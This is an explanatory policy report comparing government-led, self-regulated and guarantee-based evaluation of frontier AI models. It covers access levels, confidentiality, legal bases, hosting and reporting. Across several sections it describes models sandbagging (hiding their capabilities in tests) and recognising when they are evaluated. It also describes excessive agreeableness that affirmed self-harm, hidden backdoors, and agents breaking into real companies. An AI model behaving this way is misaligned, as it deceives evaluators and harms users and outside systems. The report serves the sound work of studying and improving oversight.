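# Government-led AI evaluation compared with self-regulation and guarantees: security, transparency and efficiency

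## Who tests an AI model, on whose computers, and who has to believe the result

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. An evaluator may ask the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers, have experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), or give it software tools and a long task to work through on its own. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Regulators, customers and insurers also use them, usually without having seen the test, so they need some reason to trust the reported results.

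Three arrangements can give people a reason to believe the result of a test. In government-led evaluation, a public body decides what to test and receives the result. In self-regulation, the company that trained the model sets the tests, the thresholds and the consequences, even if it invites outsiders to take part. In a guarantee-based approach, trust depends on special hardware, a mathematical proof or money at stake, and less on anyone's word. The arrangements differ in how well they protect secrets, how much outsiders can learn and check, and how much they cost.

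### Four roles

Every evaluation involves a developer, an evaluator, an infrastructure provider and a relying party. The developer is the company that trained the model and holds its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The evaluator designs or runs the tests and reports the result. The infrastructure provider supplies the computers, the cloud service or the isolated test environment. The relying party acts on the result without having run the test. Relying parties include users, policymakers, investors and insurers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

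One organisation often fills several roles. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers is also the evaluator and the infrastructure provider. If it lets an outsider send questions to the model over the internet, it shares the evaluator's role but still provides the infrastructure.

Who can repeat a test of an AI model depends partly on who provides the infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it runs on. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues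 found that control of the design without control of the infrastructure never gave more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from public documents. Their definition of independence also includes the ability to repeat a test, so part of the finding follows from the definition. Even so, an evaluator using borrowed machines cannot check an old result once the lender withdraws them.

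### How each arrangement fills the roles

The developer is the same in every arrangement, but different parties fill the other roles. What a relying party has to trust depends on who fills them.

| Arrangement | Evaluator | Infrastructure provider | What the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led evaluation | The public body's staff or contractors | The public body or a contractor | The competence and independence of the public body |
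| Self-regulation | The developer, or testers it picks | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer's account, backed by reputation and contracts |
| Guarantee: attested hardware | Whoever supplies the test that the hardware runs | The owner of the attested machine | The chip maker and whoever checks the chip's signature |
| Guarantee: mathematical proof | Whoever chooses the computation to prove | Usually the developer | The mathematics and the choice of test |
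| Guarantee: financial commitment | An insurer, a bondholder or a tester they appoint | Any of the parties | The payer's solvency and the terms of payment |

Government-led evaluation takes the choice of tests away from the company with a commercial interest in the outcome. State evaluators can also use security information that private testers lack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* claims this advantage for the institute's own work. Self-regulation leaves the choice of tests with the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models already in use, describes a regime in which participating companies set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. Brundage and colleagues object that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

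"Guarantee-based" has no fixed meaning in the research literature; here it covers three mechanisms. Attested hardware is a processor that signs a statement of which software it is running, typically inside a secure enclave, a part of the chip whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. A mathematical proof lets an outsider check that a specific computation, such as a benchmark run on a particular model, produced the stated result; a zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the model's weights. A financial commitment is insurance, a bond or similar promise under which somebody loses money if a specified harm occurs or a claim turns out false.

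None of these methods removes the need for trust. *Beyond Training* finds that pure self-regulation cannot supply attestation, because a trusted third party must verify it. A proof that a benchmark ran correctly does not show that the benchmark tested the right things. An insurance policy gives the insurer a reason to investigate, but the payment itself does not show what the model can do.

### What a pass and a fail each prove

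Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer systems. If the model breaks into one, it has the ability. If it does not, it may lack the ability, but it is also possible that the evaluator prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools, that its safety training made it refuse, or that it held back. A test therefore establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, and finding no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one.

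*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old example of a test that badly underestimated a model's abilities. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. A second team then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

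GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the problem remains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst possible. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive tendency to agree with users, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The AI Security Institute likewise does not regard its own test results as certificates of safety.

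Passing an evaluation is still some evidence that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle assess the risk of misuse by people, if they are better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. An evaluator who is allowed to retrain the model, or who has a version without safety training, has this advantage over an ordinary criminal. The advantage disappears if the weights leak, and a well-funded state might match it even without a leak. The argument also fails for a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

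Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation. The AI Security Institute lists the usual methods:

- rewording the prompts and adjusting the settings that govern how the model picks its words;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples from the field under test;
- breaking through safeguards that make the model refuse;
- building better scaffolding.

Elicitation will also exaggerate a model's ability if the evaluator tunes the prompts or the model on the same tasks used for scoring, so careful evaluators keep the two sets of tasks separate.

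Sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities in a test, is harder to deal with. A model might do this to serve some aim of its own, a dishonest developer might train it to, or a clumsy attempt to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it. A model that underperforms only in tests must first recognise a test, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now recognise tests more often. In one case that the Singapore document cites, the testing organisation Apollo Research declined to treat its results as reliable evidence about the alignment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

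Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, remains hard to detect. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones, although further training on a correct example did recover the hidden performance. Other researchers look for traces of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) briefly reviews this method and reports that its success varies from model to model and carries over badly between types of deception. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the training method requires examples of correct answers, which nobody has for an attack that no human has yet invented. Both techniques also require more access than a chat window provides, so an evaluator's ability to look for sandbagging depends on what access the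 developer grants.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and the internal activity they produce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between these two. Its three levels combine access to the model with information about it and time to work, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

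| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, including a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, topics kept out of the training data, safeguards in use, bare statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probability that the model gave to each piece of output | How the developer ran its internal tests, and the model's settings in use | At least 20 business days |
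| AL3 (white-box) | Full view of internal activity, and training with a method of the evaluator's choice | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Each higher level of access provides better evidence. An evaluator who sees output probabilities can read how likely an answer is, while a black-box tester has to estimate it by asking the same question many times. Fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompting misses. Seeing a model's internal activity allows attacks and checks that have no black-box equivalent. Black-box methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour.

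Each step also exposes more. Careful analysis of output probabilities can reveal a model's size and internal dimensions. Fine-tuning produces records of how to defeat the safeguards, and those records are dangerous if they leak. White-box access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, visits to the developer's premises, and controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 within reach today. That judgement is plausible but only partly tested, because they worked from what companies had published and knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a proprietary model.

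Time is often the tightest constraint on an evaluation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can sign, treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More time does not fully make up for shallow access to a model, but a team with no time to use deep access gains little from it.

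### The confidentiality problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators, like developers, have confidential information to protect, and that current practice neglects it. Discussions of access usually focus on the risk to the developer.

The developer wants to protect the model's weights, design, training methods, training data and the details of its safeguards, but an evaluator needs some of this to test the model properly. The evaluator wants to protect its questions. If they get into training data, the next test measures memory instead of ability, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. The evaluator may also want to hide its methods, because a developer that knows exactly what earns a good score can raise the score without improving the model. But the developer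 has a reason to watch the evaluator work, to make sure nobody is stealing or misusing the model.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private. In their notation, Pₘ is what the owner wants to keep private and Rₑ is what the evaluator requires from the owner, while Pₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep private and Rₘ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem exists when Pₘ ∩ Rₑ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ are both non-empty.

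In an ordinary test, either the evaluator risks exposing its questions or the developer risks exposing its model's weights, depending on whose computers run the model. Outside evaluators commonly send their questions to an interface that the developer hosts. This protects the weights, but the developer could record every question, and the evaluator cannot verify a promise not to. This is why the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. If the model runs on the evaluator's machines instead, the questions are safe, but the developer has to trust someone else with its weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the option of using government hardware in a secure facility for sensitive evaluations. The developer would then have to trust the government with its weights, which it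 may find easier or harder than trusting a private firm.

Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how a company can cheat if it knows when its product is being tested. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and changed the engine's behaviour during it. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout. It could also submit one version of a model and release another, so the evaluator needs a way to confirm that the two are the same.

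There are two serious arguments against letting evaluators keep their methods secret. The public cannot easily criticise hidden tests, which can protect a bad evaluator. Developers also know their models best, and after an early outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators to address the first problem. For the second, they suggest that the developer share more information about the model, and they accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. This second answer is reasonable where a developer might game the test, but weaker for routine work, because evaluators rarely have time to duplicate effort.

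A double-blind evaluation would let the evaluator keep its questions from the developer and the developer keep its model's weights from the evaluator. A neutral intermediary could host the questions and the weights, if both sides trusted it. Cryptography and secure enclaves might achieve the same with less need to trust a third party, but the early enclave demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only benchmarks and still showed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

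### Security, transparency and efficiency

Security is how well an arrangement protects the model's weights, the secret test material and outside systems during the evaluation. Outside systems are at risk because a model being tested for hacking ability can attack a real network if its isolation fails. One sign of security is a complete log of the people and machines that could read the weights, read the test questions or reach the internet during the test.

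Transparency concerns who can learn what the evaluator tested, how it ran the tests and what it found, and who can check this information. Evaluators can rarely publish everything, because some details would help thieves or attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose a summary or redacted report for the public and a full one for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. One sign of transparency is a report that identifies the exact model version and describes how the evaluator elicited its capabilities in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the work.

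Efficiency is how much time, money and skilled staff an arrangement needs to produce evidence of a given strength. The simplest indicator is the number of expert working days between first access and the final report.

The words "of a given strength" matter because weak evidence takes less time and effort to produce. According to the AI Security Institute, automated tests take a few days and give low confidence, while full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. A developer's automated check will therefore look more efficient than a government's red-teaming exercise if the comparison ignores the strength of the evidence. The same problem affects comparisons of security, because a test that gives the evaluator almost no access is unlikely to leak much but may provide only weak evidence.

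Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for the comparison, the four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Charnock's access levels instead describe what the evaluator was allowed to use. Level 1 of the assurance scale corresponds to the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, when the paper was written.

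Even a single grade can hide the difference between how certain it is that a test ran as reported and how likely such a test was to reveal the danger. Attested hardware or a proof can establish almost completely that the test ran as reported, but this doesn't show that the test would have revealed the danger. A skilled government team may design a test that would reveal it and still ask the public to trust that the test was run as described. The date of the evidence also matters, because a developer can alter a model after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

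## Setting up and running a government-led evaluation

A public body that wants to test an AI model needs a legal basis, a rule for choosing models, people to write the tests, access to the model and a place to run it. It then runs the tests, reports the results and decides what should follow. The early choices limit the later ones. For example, a government that tests a model with the developer's consent can give advice but usually has no power to order a change.

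### Finding a legal basis

A government can base an evaluation on a voluntary agreement, the terms of a purchase, a legal power to inspect models, or a legal duty on developers to complete an assessment before release.

The UK relies on voluntary agreements. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in which the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. This work informs the government about the risks and shows the companies what to repair. Both companies gave the institute non-public tools and non-public details of their safeguards.

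The United States began in the same way in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 its successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

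The Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches a September 2026 order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre's work still depends on consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among the centre's tasks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

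Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and a framework for cooperation with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give it access to the model, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

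Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* shortens this to "up to 30 days before release", which could be misread as public release. If a developer follows the whole sequence, the model goes to the government, then to the partners and then to the public, so evaluators could have more than 30 days before public release. But the first stage lasts at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the 20 that Charnock and colleagues treat as the minimum an outside evaluator needs. The order sets no minimum for any stage, so a developer that offered a week would also comply.

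The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration completed the framework by its August deadline, though the White House has not published it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short. A company that takes part gets closer cooperation with security agencies, but may also have to answer harder questions about its model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

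Article 92 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate serious EU-wide risks. The Commission can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. It does not have to test every model, so a developer can release one in the EU that the Commission has never evaluated.

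Before releasing a generative AI service with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" in China, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with a registry that the Cyberspace Administration of China manages. These duties come from the country's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which Carvao (2026) describes in the opinion article *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The state thus sets the requirement and receives the filing, while the provider does at least part of the testing. Carvao stresses that the Chinese system also serves to control information, which is not an aim of the American one.

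Government purchasing offers a narrower route. NIST reports that its centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement. A developer can refuse evaluation, but may lose the sale.

| Legal basis | Developers it reaches | When the test happens | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement (UK, US) | Those that sign | Before or after release, as agreed | The government gets no special access |
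| Purchase (US) | Those that want to sell to the government | Before the government buys | The government can buy elsewhere |
| Power to inspect (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | When the Commission opens an evaluation | The Commission can impose a fine |
| Duty before release (China) | Providers of public-facing services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Before public release | The provider breaks the rules if it launches |

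Voluntary agreements have given evaluators deep access. The UK institute credits its results partly to information shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers often give the US centre models with reduced safeguards or none. A developer compelled by law may share only what the law requires. But voluntary agreements do not bind developers that decline to sign, and a company has less reason to sign the more it has to hide. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 US agreements did not cover every frontier developer.

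A voluntary scheme that rests on executive policy can also change quickly. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the US centre later renegotiated the agreements it had inherited. The scheme may soon change again. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks. Carvao would prefer Congress to write a law that defines a narrow class of models, names the risks, protects trade secrets and sets time limits.

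The main objection to compulsory review is delay. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who fears that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts some review but wants it to take "a few days or a few weeks". A few days would be enough for automated tests, but a full red-teaming exercise by experts would take longer.

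### Choosing which models to test

In a voluntary scheme, developers have a large say in which models the government evaluates. A compulsory scheme needs a rule for which models to evaluate, and lawmakers can base it on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or who will use it.

The EU AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers know this figure before they finish training, so they can tell which rules will apply. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model with good scaffolding may be more capable than a larger one without it.

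Executive Order 14409 selects models by capability instead. This is closer to what the government cares about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs the full evaluation. The order does not define the threshold, and the benchmarks behind it are classified. A developer may therefore be unable to tell on its own whether its model qualifies, which is presumably why the framework lets it ask.

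China's rule depends on a service's likely influence over the public. That suits a government concerned with what people read, but it would be a poor way to find a model with only a few hundred users that is good at breaking into computers.

A government can evaluate an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, because the weights are public. NIST's centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Evaluators can download such a model, run it on their own machines, inspect its internal activity and keep their questions secret. The drawback is that the public can get the weights as soon as the government can, and the developer cannot take them back once people have copied them.

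The selection rule should also cover new versions of a model, since later changes can make a result out of date. The US agreements allow the centre to evaluate a model after release as well as before it. A written rule could, for example, require a new test whenever the developer fine-tunes the model or gives it access to a new kind of tool.

### Deciding who writes the tests

A government can lead an evaluation without writing the tests itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting them written and uses "AISI" for a national AI safety or security institute.

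| Who writes the test | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government institute | Independence, good information security, access to classified material | Uses many public resources and does little to build up outside expertise |
| The institute together with contractors | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, possible access to classified material | Uses many public resources and takes effort to coordinate |
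| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments, repetition by several teams, growth of the field | Less quality control and less public accountability |
| The AI developer | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest and less outside oversight |

The choice takes two steps. The government first works out who is able to write a given test, and then who among them should. The memo's abstract counts nine criteria for this, although its main text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

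- how rare the necessary subject expertise is;
- whether the work needs classified information or security clearances;
- how urgently the government needs the test;
- how important it is to prevent the harm, and whether the writer has good reason to help prevent it.

The other four concern the method of testing:

- how much access to the model the writer needs;
- what the test costs to develop;
- what technical skill the method demands, such as experience in drawing out a model's abilities;
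- how easily a public body can check that the test works, which depends partly on its documentation.

Once the government knows who can write a test, it asks who would produce a good one fastest and who is independent enough for the risk being tested. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government also has to ask whether it would notice a faulty test and how long that would take.

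Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples. The first is a test, using deep access to a model, of whether it can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. They assign this to government institutes because it may need classified information and the possible harm is very large. The second is a study of whether a model helps people towards such weapons using unclassified information. Researchers would compare how well people perform a relevant task with and without the model. For this, they recommend grants to several outside groups, and perhaps requiring developers to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for the third example, black-box tests of cyber misuse, because many people outside government know the field and much of the information is public.

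The American order puts its cyber benchmarks in a classified process instead. Secrecy makes sense for tests that draw on secret software flaws or intelligence about foreign hackers, which outside groups could not use. There is less reason to classify routine hacking exercises, because independent researchers could then not repeat them or point out their mistakes.

Outside groups also have conflicts of interest. A testing company that depends on fees from AI developers may hesitate to give them bad news. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public institute could negotiate access to models on a testing group's behalf, so that the group depends less on the developer's goodwill. The institute could also accredit testing groups and take on some of their legal liability for a few years. These measures require government money and attention, but they spread the work and reduce the damage if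 a government institute loses its funding, which is a serious risk according to the memo.

Thurnherr and colleagues draw on a comparison by Stein and colleagues (2024) of nine auditing regimes in other industries. Publicly accountable bodies tended to be more involved where the risk was high and the information sensitive, but too much involvement could make a regime less efficient. A government with few skilled testers might therefore write the most sensitive tests itself and pay others for the rest.

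Test writers should give the people who run a test a record of how they developed it. Those people may need to know which prompts the writers tried, how they chose the questions and what access they had. Without this information, a government team can run the test correctly and still misread the score.

### Getting access

An access agreement should name the exact model versions the developer will supply and the date testing can start. It should state whether evaluators may fine-tune the model, whether they will get a version without safeguards, and which internal documents they can read. It also needs rules on who may see the results. If the parties leave these points until the model is ready, they will be negotiating during the days meant for testing.

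How much access evaluators need to a model depends on how people will use it. If a developer plans to publish the weights, criminals will be able to fine-tune the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues want evaluators to be able to do so too. In some cases they would test a closed model in the same way, because its weights might leak. This demanding standard makes most sense for models whose theft could cause great harm.

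Developers will want protection in return. Executive Order 14409 makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and to protections against insider risk, meaning theft or misuse by people with legitimate access. Insider risk is particularly relevant because government testing can involve many people. Under the May 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. A wider group brings knowledge of weapons and intelligence that one small centre is unlikely to have, but it also increases the number of people who could leak information.

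Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for such promises. In March, the US centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Until such methods work for large models and complicated tests, a government can use the simpler precautions that Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as visits to the developer's premises and controlled interfaces.

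### Choosing where the test runs

The test can run on the developer's systems, in a government facility or on a commercial cloud service. Whoever hosts it controls the machines, and therefore much of what anyone can later check.

| Host | What it can see | What it can log | What it can verify | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, and normally every question and answer | All use of the model | Which version ran, though others must take its word | Access to a version, a tool or internal data |
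| Government facility | The tests, the results and whatever the developer brings in | Everything that people and machines do there | Which files ran, and with which settings | Entry, network connections or further use |
| Commercial cloud | The customer's account and its use of hardware | Who used how much computing, and when | The customer's identity and the general type of work | Service to a customer |

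Running the test on the developer's systems is quick and keeps the weights where they are. It is a reasonable choice when the evaluator needs only ordinary access and the questions are not secret, but a poor one when they are classified.

A government facility suits classified work, and the US agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments. The government needs enough AI chips to run the model there and must protect everything it collects. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive model details and cyber-threat data together in federal systems could attract attackers. A facility holding several companies' model weights would be a more valuable target than any one of those companies.

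A government can rent chips from a commercial cloud provider instead of building a data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what a cloud company could do for a regulator. It covers the training and use of advanced models, not the hosting of government tests, and it builds its proposal around the Biden order that Trump later rescinded. But its analysis of what a provider can observe does not depend on that order, and most of it also applies to evaluations.

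Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. One is securer, which means protecting buildings, machines and networks. Large providers can spread the cost of this protection over many customers, and some already hold classified government data. Customers still have to protect their own accounts and software, so a careless evaluator could expose a model even on a well-defended cloud.

As a record keeper, the provider stores information about its customers and their use of computing, much of which it already collects for billing. After an incident, these records can help investigators link activity on a machine to an account and then to a person or company. If a model under test attacked an outside system, the records could help show when the attack started and which machines took part. Records that the evaluator cannot alter are especially useful if the evaluator's own mistake led to the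 incident.

As a verifier, a cloud provider can check a customer's identity, estimate how much computing a job used and probably tell whether the job was training or inference (running a finished model). It cannot confirm that a particular evaluation took place unless it can read the customer's code and data, because an evaluation consists largely of inference and may look much like ordinary use. The provider could tell a regulator whether a developer used its machines in a given week, but not whether the developer ran the required biological-weapons test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which relies on secure enclaves, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the data.

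As an enforcer, the provider can limit or cut off a customer's access to computing. This could serve as an emergency stop during an evaluation if the parties agree in advance who may order it. But the provider could also interrupt a test for commercial reasons.

Cloud companies are often not neutral. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic. Microsoft and Google DeepMind signed the May 2026 agreements as developers, and Microsoft and Google also sell cloud services. A government that tests a Google model on Google's cloud gains very little separation from the developer. It can use a competitor's cloud, but the developer may not want to put its weights there. For the most valuable models, a government facility could be the only host that both sides accept.

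### Running the test

Before testing starts, the evaluator should record the exact model version, its settings, its system prompt and its safeguards. If the evaluator holds the weights, it can compute a digital fingerprint of the files and compare it with that of the version the developer releases. If it tests on the developer's systems, it can only make a weaker check, such as later asking the public version some of the same questions and comparing the answers. Even matching weights would not show that the two versions have the same safeguards or tools.

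The evaluator then checks that the test environment is properly isolated. This matters most for a model with hacking tools, since agents broke into real companies in the weeks before the American framework was ready. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to watch it and know whom to call if the model reaches an outside system. Testers can start from the key practices that NIST's centre has published for incident readiness and response in training and evaluation.

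With the environment ready, the team tries to get the model's best performance, using separate tasks for practice and for scoring. It helps if the developer has never seen the scoring tasks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new American programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. A government can keep such data secret for years and use it on many models, which would be hard for a small testing company to afford.

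Evaluators should read at least a sample of the model's work as well as its scores. An agent can pass a task by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in the scoring software, and it can fail because a tool broke. Either way, the score would be a poor measure of the ability being tested. Reading long transcripts takes up skilled staff's time, which is one reason careful agent tests cost more than question-and-answer benchmarks.

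Evaluators also need to plan their analysis. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 recommends that they adopt an explicit statistical model for their results. Suppose an AI model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Its score on those tasks is exactly 60%, but this is only an estimate of how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the estimate is less certain if the 100 tasks resemble one another. A government that wants to compare the score with a legal threshold should decide beforehand whether the threshold refers to performance on the tested tasks or on tasks of that kind in general.

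### Reporting the result

A report can go to the developer, other parts of government, selected researchers or the public. The developer needs technical detail to fix faults. Other agencies need to know what an attacker could do with the model. The public mainly needs to know which model the government tested, for which risks, under what conditions and with what overall result.

In practice, the United States has favoured the first two groups. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Executive Order 14409 allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the agencies.

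The UK institute has published some of its methods and results. But it referred readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites for an account of its joint work with the US centre on the two companies' safeguards. This is better than publishing nothing, and the companies know the technical details. But it lets them decide how to present their own weaknesses, which is awkward for a relying party that wanted an independent view.

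Car safety testing is an example of fuller publication. American officials crash cars into walls, analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An AI evaluator cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers.

A government could solve part of this problem by writing separate public and confidential reports, as Thurnherr and colleagues propose for developers' own evaluations. It could publish the scope, the dates, the level of access and a general finding while keeping dangerous questions and answers secret. It could also announce the publication date in advance, which would make it harder for officials or developers to hold back an embarrassing result unnoticed.

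The agreement should give the developer a chance to correct errors and remove trade secrets before publication, but not a veto. Setting a time limit for comments and noting any remaining disagreements in the report would keep the developer's review from blocking publication.

### Deciding what follows

An evaluation has more effect if the parties know beforehand what a bad result will lead to. Otherwise they will argue about the threshold days before a launch, when a great deal of money depends on the answer.

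Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluation usually leads to feedback for the developer. The US centre describes its agreements as a way to drive voluntary product improvements, and Carvao reports that the centre's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Feedback can be quick and effective when the developer also wants to fix the fault, but it is much less useful when the fix would delay a profitable release.

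Executive Order 14409 adds an option for staged release. If a model counts as covered, its developer can work with the government to choose partners who receive it early and use it to strengthen their defences. But the designation does not require the developer to delay the public release, add safeguards or even grant access.

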